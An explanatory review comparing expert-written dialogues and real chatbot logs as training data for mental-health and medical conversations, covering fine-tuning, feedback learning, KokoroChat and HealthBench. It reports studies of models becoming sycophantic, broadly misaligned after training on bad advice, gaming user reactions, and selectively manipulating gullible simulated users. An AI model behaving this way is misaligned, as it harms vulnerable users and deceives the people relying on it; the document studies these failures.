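# Expert-Written Dialogues and Real Conversation Logs as Training Data for Sensitive Domains

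## The two kinds of training data and what a model learns from them

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words come next. Developers who want one to respond to people about illness, suicide, abuse or addiction must either show it good answers or score the answers it produces. They mainly use two kinds of material. In an expert-written dialogue, qualified professionals write both an invented user's messages and the replies they consider right. A conversation log records what a real person typed to a chatbot and what the chatbot answered. Most projects mix the two, and many add transcripts of counselling sessions, role-plays, forum threads or text from other models.

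### One message, four replies

*Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (Lahnala, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a study of mental health communities on the discussion site Reddit, quotes a real message from someone just out of hospital. The person writes that every day is a struggle with the thought that everyone is an undercover agent, though they no longer feel suicidal. They ask whether other people have got over such thoughts or whether this is for life.

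On the forum, a licensed counsellor replied by calling the paranoid thoughts "scared thoughts", suggesting that the poster set their content aside, and asking what the poster could do in those moments to feel safer. Most answers on such forums come from fellow sufferers and other lay people, who wrote about nine in ten of the 102,383 comments in the study. These peers used "I" and "we" more than the professionals did and wrote more about the past, while the professionals used "you" more and wrote more about the future. A peer's reply to this post might begin "I went through this two years ago" and describe how it ended.

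In an expert-written dialogue, a clinician would make up a similar message and answer it. The reply might acknowledge the fear without confirming that the agents exist, and ask whether the person is safe tonight and has a follow-up appointment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a comparable model answer to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The answer tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a short exercise to calm panic, and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line.

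In a conversation log, the reply is whatever the chatbot produced. It may be as good as the clinician's, or it may accept the user's premise and help work out which neighbours are agents. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines some 391,000 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had gone wrong, three of whom felt that someone was watching them. It reports sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in the logs of both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. This shows that logs contain such replies, but a sample of 19 troubled users cannot show how common they are among users in general.

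A session transcript, the record of a real conversation between a client and a human professional, would contain the same worry somewhere in the middle. The counsellor's reply might be only "Was it like that on the bus again?", which makes sense to two people who have met before. Such conversations are long. *Interactive Agents* (Qiu and Lan, 2024) describes 550 real counselling dialogues that average 40 turns each.

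### Changing the model or instructing it

Developers first pre-train a model on a vast body of text, mostly from the internet, by having it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer the user. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, answers in two sentences.

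Part of that further training is fine-tuning, which continues the prediction exercise on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Prompting puts instructions, such as "act as a psychotherapist", before the conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. In an interview with Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Nick Jacobson, who leads the development of the therapy chatbot Therabot, describes both methods and a third, in which the system looks up relevant passages in a store of documents and adds them to the prompt. He considers prompting alone probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies, though he has an obvious stake in that judgement because his team fine-tunes on expert material.

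### The fine-tuning objective

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, written θ, so as to maximise

$$\sum_{(h,\,r)} \log p_\theta(r \mid h)$$

where *h* is the conversation so far, *r* is the reply that follows it in the training data, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to producing exactly that reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Suppose a clinician's reply opens with "That sounds frightening", and the model gives "frightening" a probability of 0.1 after the first two words. That word contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the contribution rises to about −0.7.

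The user's words serve only as context for predicting the reply. Developers enforce this with a mask. The loss function in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) multiplies each token's term by one if the token belongs to the reply and by zero if it belongs to the user. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the same restriction to questions about the heart. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reverses the mask, fine-tuning on the user's turns to produce a model that simulates the user.

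A long conversation can yield many training examples. Qiu and Lan cut each counselling dialogue into pieces that end with a counsellor's reply, so the model learns to produce each reply from everything before it. Lambert describes an alternative that trains the model only on the last reply and uses the earlier ones as context. If a chatbot goes wrong halfway through a logged conversation, the choice of method determines which of its replies the new model learns to imitate.

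The sum doesn't measure whether a reply is true, kind or safe. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters by keeping the user side constant and changing the replies. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, and write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers behaved normally, but those fine-tuned on wrong answers gave malicious or illegal advice even on unrelated subjects. For example, after training on bad car-maintenance tips, a model asked for ways to make money quickly proposed robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to catch by skimming, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar effect in OLMo 3 7B, a small open model.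 Over 95% of its test answers were acceptable before fine-tuning, but under 60% were after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

These datasets were collections of deliberately bad answers, which real logs are not. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text that people had written naturally, broad misbehaviour appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. The damage is also reversible, since 200 good examples fully suppressed it in a model fine-tuned on insecure code. A few poor replies in a large log are therefore unlikely to make a model misbehave broadly, but it may still copy them when responding to a similar user.

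A model can also learn the wrong things from good replies. Qiu and Lan found that models fine-tuned on real counselling sessions tended to produce clients' names, fragments of questionnaires and the phrase "our counseling time is up". Counsellors had good reason to write these things in their sessions, but the models repeated them to people who had no appointment.

The user's messages determine which situations the model is trained to respond to. Fine-tuning directly raises the probability of good replies only to the conversations in the data, and good replies elsewhere depend on how well the model generalises. Lambert therefore recommends prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use. This resemblance includes length. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many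 messages later, give an answer that breaks its safeguards. OpenAI does not attribute this to a shortage of long training conversations, though such a shortage would produce the same pattern.

### Who wrote each side

The two sides of a training conversation may therefore have different authors, or one person or program may write both. The table groups the data by who wrote the user side (what the person in need says) and who wrote the reply side (what the model learns to answer).

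| User side written by | Reply side: qualified professional | Reply side: peer or other lay person | Reply side: language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real person in need** | Session transcript; forum post with a professional's answer; logged message with a new expert reply | Peer forum thread | Conversation log |
| **Someone inventing or acting a user** | Expert-written dialogue; role-play dialogue | Prompt and answer by hired writers | Test conversation in which an expert poses as a user |
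| **Language model** | Generated message with an expert reply | Generated message with a lay reply | Synthetic dialogue |

In a role-play dialogue, a professional answers someone playing the client. A language model writes both sides of a synthetic dialogue, though experts may guide the model. Qiu and Lan had GPT-4 play both client and counsellor in 1,000 conversations, but human counsellors wrote the client descriptions.

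The top right cell holds the largest collections. *WildChat* (2024) is a public set of over a million logs, which its creators have used to fine-tune open chatbots. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that although the users are real people, the replies come mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, between April 2023 and May 2024. Fine-tuning on these logs unchanged therefore trains a new model to answer like those two.

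Developers can also keep one side of a conversation and replace the other. If a clinician writes a new answer to a logged message, the example moves to the top left cell, because it pairs a real situation with a reply that a professional endorses. OpenAI reports that clinicians wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts for its 2025 update of ChatGPT. It does not state whether users or staff wrote the prompts, so these examples could belong in any row of the left-hand column.

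The best-known early project to combine these sources was InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who were not clinicians, to write answers for fine-tuning. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts at this stage, and customers wrote 1,430, although people often describe the recipe as real users' prompts with hired writers' answers. The team needed invented prompts at first because customers rarely gave instructions to a model that could not yet follow them. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the later stages, which used scores. The annotators marked 0.9% of the fine-tuning prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of those for the next stage. This may be because invented prompts contain fewer painful subjects, although the two sets also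 differed in other ways.

### Learning from scores

Preference training needs no ideal answer. The model produces two or more replies to the same message, and a person says which is better. Developers usually use many of these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a single score. The standard formula sets the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. The reward model can then rate replies that nobody has read. Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the compared pairs. Both methods provide examples of what to avoid, which imitation lacks. But the scores are only as good as the judges, who may be clinicians, contractors or the users themselves, and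 Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply to a message, receives a score for it, and is adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. The training data can be user messages alone. In InstructGPT's last stage, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,144 customer prompts and no human answers to them. The score may come from a reward model, a program that checks the answer, or a grader that applies a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Because a model can learn to get high scores from an imperfect scorer without giving better replies, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty whenever the model drifted from its fine-tuned starting point. Verma (2026) argues in *What Broke & Why* that fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against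 a program teaches judgement. That last method suits counselling poorly, since no program can check a reply to a frightened person as it checks a sum. A bad scorer can also do harm even if the model is never shown a bad answer. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its own inaccurate advice, and in many of the fields they tried, it became broadly misaligned.

### What makes a domain sensitive

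Here, a domain is sensitive if a poor reply can seriously harm the person asking and the conversation is private. Examples include illness, suicide, abuse and addiction. Logs of these conversations are hard to obtain because they are private, and a model trained to imitate every reply in them may learn harmful ones.

The dangerous cases are also rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of a million messages would include about 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Developers therefore have to search their logs for these conversations or rely on experts to imagine them accurately.

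Experts also don't always agree on the right reply. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings. An expert-written dialogue usually contains one professional's answer, and the model is trained on it as the only correct one, even when a colleague would have rated it undesirable.

Signs of danger can be faint and scattered through an otherwise ordinary conversation, so sometimes no single message is enough to reveal the danger. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2026 when it described its work on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time. Training a model for such cases requires whole conversations, which disclose far more about a person than a single message does.

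## How conversation logs are turned into training data

Suppose a user tells a chatbot at three in the morning that they have stopped taking lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, that they have never thought so clearly, and that they will resign tomorrow to start a company. The chatbot congratulates them on trusting their instincts. The user replies "finally someone gets it" and taps a heart. A developer who has this log can keep the user's message and discard the answer, train a new model to imitate the answer, or treat the reply and the heart as evidence that the answer was good. The last two options would both teach the model to congratulate people who stop taking their medication.

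### From stored traffic to a dataset

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta prepares logs for training. The model, which went through 15 versions, plays the characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Filters first remove conversations that break safety rules or contain identifying details. A program then converts each remaining message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and removes messages whose embeddings are nearly the same. Finally, the developers adjust the mix so that, for example, at least 10% of the sample is opening exchanges and no single character supplies more than 3%.

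These steps suit a general product better than a sensitive domain. A safety filter that rejects every mention of suicide removes the messages a crisis model most needs, and pruning may reduce fifty similar pleas for help to a handful. Searching for rare crises can also introduce bias. Nie's team once looked for difficult conversations by picking those whose replies got low average scores from a reward model. But the reward model scored long conversations low whatever their quality, so role-play and romance appeared four times too often. The team now picks messages whose candidate replies get widely different scores.

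Annotators then read each selected conversation, answer questions about the last reply, rank alternatives and rewrite poor ones. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, which is not a clinical standard. Labelling with a language model is cheaper. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find messages in which users comment on the previous reply, and compared the results with the researchers' own labels for 109 conversations. The model found 36% of these messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain such comments. The human labellers agreed with one another much better, with a kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

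### Keeping only the user's messages

Developers can keep only the user messages from a log, which show what people ask and how they word it, and get new replies from another source, such as a stronger model or a clinician. Nie and colleagues use rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies to a logged message, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring reply enters the training set if its score passes a threshold.

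Replacing the replies in conversation logs with another model's answers can work very well. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 randomly chosen logged conversations and fine-tuned two small models on them. On WildBench, a test made of difficult real requests, Mistral-7B's score rose from −19 to 49 or 56, depending on which logs supplied the messages. Vicuna-7B's rose only from 26 to about 29. Users' opinions of the original replies contributed nothing to these gains. The models learned to write like GPT-4o-mini, so they would also learn its errors, including any about lithium.

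Long conversations cause more trouble, because a user's second message responds to a reply that the developer has deleted. "Finally someone gets it" makes no sense after a new answer that urges the user to call their psychiatrist. If the old replies stay in as context, the model may copy their style. Nie's team found that the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, even though they had removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored so that emojis could not affect the score. The team concluded that the model was picking them up from earlier turns. A flattering tone could plausibly spread the same way.

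Logs also become less useful for training as the model is updated. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on messages sent to its latest version and another on messages sent to older versions. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of the two models, the first copy scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, a measure of how much active users do with the product.

### Imitating the replies

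Training a model to imitate another chatbot is a cheap way to pass on skills, but it also passes on faults. Among the 19 troubled users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and nine discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. A model trained to imitate the sycophantic replies in those logs would learn to encourage such ideas.

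The damage can also spread to other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on wrong health advice alone was enough to cause it, and did about as much harm as wrong legal or financial advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave 360 misaligned answers out of 1,344 (26.8%) when asked 168 questions on other subjects eight times each. The rate was 34.5% for a model trained on bad financial advice and 27.3% for one trained on bad sports advice.

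*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* suggests that the model may be generalising from the advice to the kind of character who would give it. It compares this to models that, after researchers fine-tuned them on facts from one century, reasoned about other things as if it were still that century.

Ordinary logs carry less of this risk, but the risk grows when selection concentrates the errors. If a chatbot usually handled conversations about stopping psychiatric drugs badly, a developer who extracts only those conversations has built a dataset close to the ones in these experiments. Keeping only the replies that users liked could also concentrate errors if users liked replies that were wrong.

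### Learning from what users write next

Users rarely praise a chatbot, but they often tell it what to change. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. In about 26.5% of the messages, the user retried an earlier request and included some feedback, while 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback.

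The team, mostly at Meta, used these complaints to train Llama 3.1 8B. They discarded ChatGPT's replies, had Llama write its own, and then had it revise the unsatisfactory ones using what the user said next. They paired each revision with its original for direct preference optimisation, marking the revision as better. They also gave the model a persona, a short summary of that user's tastes drawn from their other conversations.

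OpenAI's o3 compared Llama's replies with ChatGPT's originals in held-out conversations. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after. It still reached 46.3% when it rewrote the replies without seeing the complaints, so the content of the complaints accounts for less than a third of the gain. Filtering mattered more, because the gain shrank to 2.5 points when the team didn't use a reward model to discard poor revisions. The team attributes the smaller gain to low-quality requests, harmful feedback and users who contradict their earlier requests.

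Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar idea. They fine-tuned small models on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote either with or without seeing the user's complaint. With WildChat data, training on the answers written with the complaint raised Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On the harder WildBench, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28 to 23 and Mistral's from 52 to 32. One possible reason is that WildBench requests are already precise, and training a model to infer unstated preferences makes it follow precise instructions less closely. The team also tried KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad mark for each reply, to make praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. Vicuna then did worse on WildBench than it had without any fine-tuning. When the team read the praised conversations, they found people thanking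 the chatbot for answering requests that it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the tests are at fault. They took 1,000 real complaints and had models revise each criticised answer both with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%. For cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, they asked a stronger Gemini model which revision was better. It chose the right one 34% of the time for Gemini Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. If model judges overlook what users notice, benchmarks that rely on those judges will undervalue feedback.

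That is a serious objection to Liu's pessimism, though the experiment tested revisions and did not train a model on them. Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). A problem counted as fixed if the revision did what the user wanted. If a user complains that a chatbot won't confirm they are being followed, a reply fixed in this sense would confirm it, which would be worse than the original.

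Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels and reward models altogether. Their method has the model compute the probability of each token in the logged reply twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message already in view. The training signal for token *i* is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(r_i \mid h, o, r_{<i})}{p_\theta(r_i \mid h, r_{<i})}$$

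where *h* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message and *r*<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the part of the reply before the token. In one of their examples, a user demands a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. If the objection cuts the probability of "water" from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely.

After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved modestly on every benchmark the team used. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on hard maths and coding prompts. The team also proves that, under idealised assumptions, the method optimises for each user's hidden preferences. Most people want that from a writing assistant, but if a user who has stopped taking lithium answers the model's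 congratulations with "finally someone gets it", training on that exchange would probably make the model more likely to congratulate them.

### Learning from ratings, reactions and departures

Heart and thumb reactions are easier to count than written complaints. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's AI assistant would receive a "Love" reaction. About one reply in a thousand receives one. They combined the model's score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested two weights for the Love score on live traffic. Love reactions rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lighter weight, compared with 28% and 16% with the heavier one.

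The model had partly learned to say goodbye because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the heavier weight, "bye" appeared in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes in consecutive turns. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. This could affect someone in distress, as in one of the team's examples, where a user says their day is going badly. The original model offers to listen and ends by asking what is on their mind, while the reply the reward model scored higher ends with a reminder that tough times are temporary and a list of resources. The reward model also penalised some justified refusals and was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

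Nie and colleagues had similar problems. Their users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying questions before it, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to stop asking them. They therefore used predicted thumbs only to help choose among candidate replies. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several time periods, which makes it easier to notice when a model is gaming one of them.

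A user leaving the conversation is the hardest reaction to interpret. Meta counted users as continuing if they wrote again within ten minutes, but someone in a crisis who stops writing may have phoned a friend, fallen asleep, given up on the chatbot or hurt themselves. Even a polite last message can mislead. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) warns that people may thank a system that has failed them, and proposes watching what they do afterwards, such as whether they buy or return a product. After a conversation about suicide, there is hardly any equivalent record of what the person did next.

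### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

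Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model also liked it, and OpenAI trusted their judgment over the testers'. User approval therefore misled OpenAI both when it trained the model and when it tested the result.

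The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That will be difficult, since Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, can be much harder to predict from a single reply.

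### Models that learn whom to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) used KTO to train Llama 3 8B on approval from users simulated by another model. In one setting, users tell a therapy chatbot that they are tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and gullible users reward it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users were gullible, it learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity stayed the same.

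Adding safety datasets helped only partly, and harmful behaviour persisted even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking task, for example, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gullible users less (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). When people asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, larger models exploited them more (+0.81), so a developer can't count on a larger model to be less affected by bad feedback. One trained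 model in that second setting replied "you'd be a fool not to try" to a 23-year-old who was considering smoking to stay thin.

These models learned only from replies they had written themselves, which kept them closer to their original safe behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues found that training on replies from other sources bypasses this protection. Logs from another chatbot contain such replies. Both studies used language models to simulate users, so they show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many users do.

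### Why approval misleads in a crisis, and what users know

A thumbs-up records what someone wanted at that moment. This is usually close enough to what is good for them, but some illnesses change what a person wants or believes. People in a manic episode often feel unusually well and find caution irritating. Someone with a persecutory delusion may find agreement a relief and take disagreement as proof that the chatbot is part of the plot. A person with anorexia may be grateful for help with eating less. Self-harm can bring brief relief, so a user may thank the chatbot for a reply that condones it before any harm appears in the log, and the harm may never appear there.

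Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might be undermining users' own judgement, for instance by endorsing beliefs about persecution or a grandiose identity. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that a chatbot biased towards agreement can lead even a perfectly rational user into false certainty.

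Users who object to a chatbot's flattery may also disappear from the data. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users who noticed the flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Another user wrote that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it". If these reactions are common, the ratings on emotional conversations come increasingly from people who have accepted the flattery.

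Still, users know things that experts miss. They can say that the crisis number doesn't work in their country, that they have already tried the breathing exercise, or that the reply felt like a lecture. Han and colleagues object to relying on trained annotators because annotators' judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Users also feel needless refusals directly. Nie's team tracked and corrected these refusals over successive versions, cutting them from over 20% to under 5% of replies to real users' messages.

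*Learning through Discernment* sensibly proposes trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. The person who stopped taking lithium can tell whether the chatbot misread their message or gave them a phone number that didn't work, so a developer should learn from those complaints. But the developer should ignore the heart they tapped, because they can't judge that night whether stopping was safe.

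## How expert-written dialogues are made, and what each source costs

If a user can't judge whether a reply about lithium is safe, someone with the expertise to do so has to write or grade it. Clinicians can do both, but they are expensive and often disagree with one another.

### From a list of situations to a finished dialogue

A project usually starts with a list of situations. A team working on bipolar disorder might list people who stopped taking lithium because they had side effects, felt well or were pregnant. It might also vary how manic each person sounds and whether anyone else is at home. OpenAI's guides of this kind, which it calls taxonomies, describe the features of sensitive conversations along with good and bad replies to them.

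The clinicians then have to agree on what a good reply is. They can each answer the same few messages, compare their answers, discuss where they disagree, and write guidelines based on that discussion. For the user who stopped lithium, they might instruct writers to ask about sleep and safety before discussing the resignation, and never to suggest a dose.

One clinician can write both sides of the dialogue. This gives the writer close control. For example, they can hide a warning sign in the sixth message to teach the model to notice it. But the writer already knows what the user will say next. In a role-play, a second person plays the user, so the counsellor has to deal with surprises, but this takes up the second person's time too.

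A second clinician then reads the dialogue and accepts, edits or rejects it. After fine-tuning, the team tests the model for situations it handles badly and writes more dialogues about those.

### KokoroChat

*KokoroChat* (Qi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese corpus of 6,589 role-play dialogues, collected between March 2020 and September 2024 on a platform where a counselling association trains its members. More than a third of the 480 participants were qualified counsellors, and the rest had studied for six months to a year. All of them took a ten-hour course in counselling by text. They were not paid, because they took part to practise.

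A session lasted about an hour. The counsellor typed at a computer and the client used LINE, a phone messaging app, as in real text counselling in Japan. The counsellor could set the topic and the client's state of mind, including whether the client was suicidal. If the counsellor did not, the client chose them. The most common topics were family problems (20.2%), work (17.0%) and mental health (14.7%). The rules barred clients from discussing their own real troubles.

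Clients reviewed each dialogue by scoring the counsellor from 0 to 5 on 20 items, such as whether the client felt heard and whether the counsellor summarised well. The average total was 63.6 out of 100. Clients could also report serious faults. Reporting a harmful remark, such as telling a grieving parent to have another child, reduced the score to zero, and reporting that they didn't want to talk to that counsellor again halved it. Clients made at least one of these reports in 215 dialogues. The team discarded sessions that had fewer than 30 messages, lasted under 30 minutes or received a 3 on every item. The remaining dialogues average 91 messages.

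This procedure is thorough, but the score reflects how a trained person felt while playing a client, so a counsellor who missed a sign of mania could still get a high score.

To test the corpus, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Japanese. They held back the 118 best-rated dialogues and trained three models, one on all 6,471 remaining dialogues, one on the 2,601 of those rated higher and one on the 3,870 rated lower. Five professional counsellors then compared replies at 100 points in the held-back dialogues. Even the model trained on the lower-rated dialogues beat the original Llama. The model trained on only the higher-rated dialogues beat the one trained on all 6,471, so adding the lower-rated dialogues made the replies worse.

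GPT-4o, which had no such training, still beat the best of the three, but it is a far larger model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of the data. The fine-tuned model scored higher on BLEU-4 (6.0 against 3.2), which measures how many four-word sequences a reply shares with the real counsellor's. Fine-tuning had taught the small model to sound like the counsellors, but they preferred GPT-4o's replies, and they liked the replies of the corpus's best-rated counsellors even more.

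Other teams have since reused the corpus. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) uses several language models to translate it into English and Chinese. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of very short counsellor replies, turned 5,592 of the dialogues into 192,598 training examples, or about 34 from each. Reuse spreads the cost of the original work over more projects, but the translated dialogues still reflect Japanese families, employers and counselling habits.

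### Experts who write criteria instead of conversations

Developers increasingly pay experts to describe and grade good answers rather than to write whole conversations. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on people training their own replacements, follows a copywriter who took such work through the data company Mercor. She and hundreds of others invented questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. According to the report, no automatic test exists for work such as financial analysis, so companies pay professionals to write down the standard for a good answer.

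A dialogue supplies one good reply to each message, while a rubric can score any number of replies, in both training and testing.

The best-known set of medical rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Some of the user messages are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail, while the model being tested generates the replies.

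Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model decides which criteria a reply meets, adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total. Suppose the lithium message had three criteria: 10 points for urging the user to contact their prescriber today, 6 for asking about sleep, and −8 for praising the decision to stop. A reply that met only the first criterion would score 10/16, or 62.5%. If it also praised the decision, it would score 2/16, or 12.5%.

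Long replies have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version about clinicians' own tasks, scores drop by 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The adjustment can change how models rank. In OpenAI's figures for the original test, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5 before the adjustment (64.2 to 63.1) but trailed clearly after it (50.9 to 57.7).

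The table gives length-adjusted scores from that source and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult cases, and HealthBench Consensus uses only the most thoroughly validated criteria.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.7 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 34.7 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
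| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Scores on the original test have hardly changed since GPT-5. OpenAI thinks the test is nearing a noise ceiling, where the remaining differences in scores are mostly random, and recommends the Professional version for comparing the best models.

Physicians now score lower than the models on these tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that when HealthBench was new, doctors could improve on older models' replies, but newer models outscored doctors working alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, even with unlimited time and web access.

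Physicians reached the same verdict when they compared replies directly, which matters because a rubric might simply favour thorough writers. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians answered health questions without AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared their answers with models' answers across 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians and found that it missed warning signs, or a need for referral, less often.

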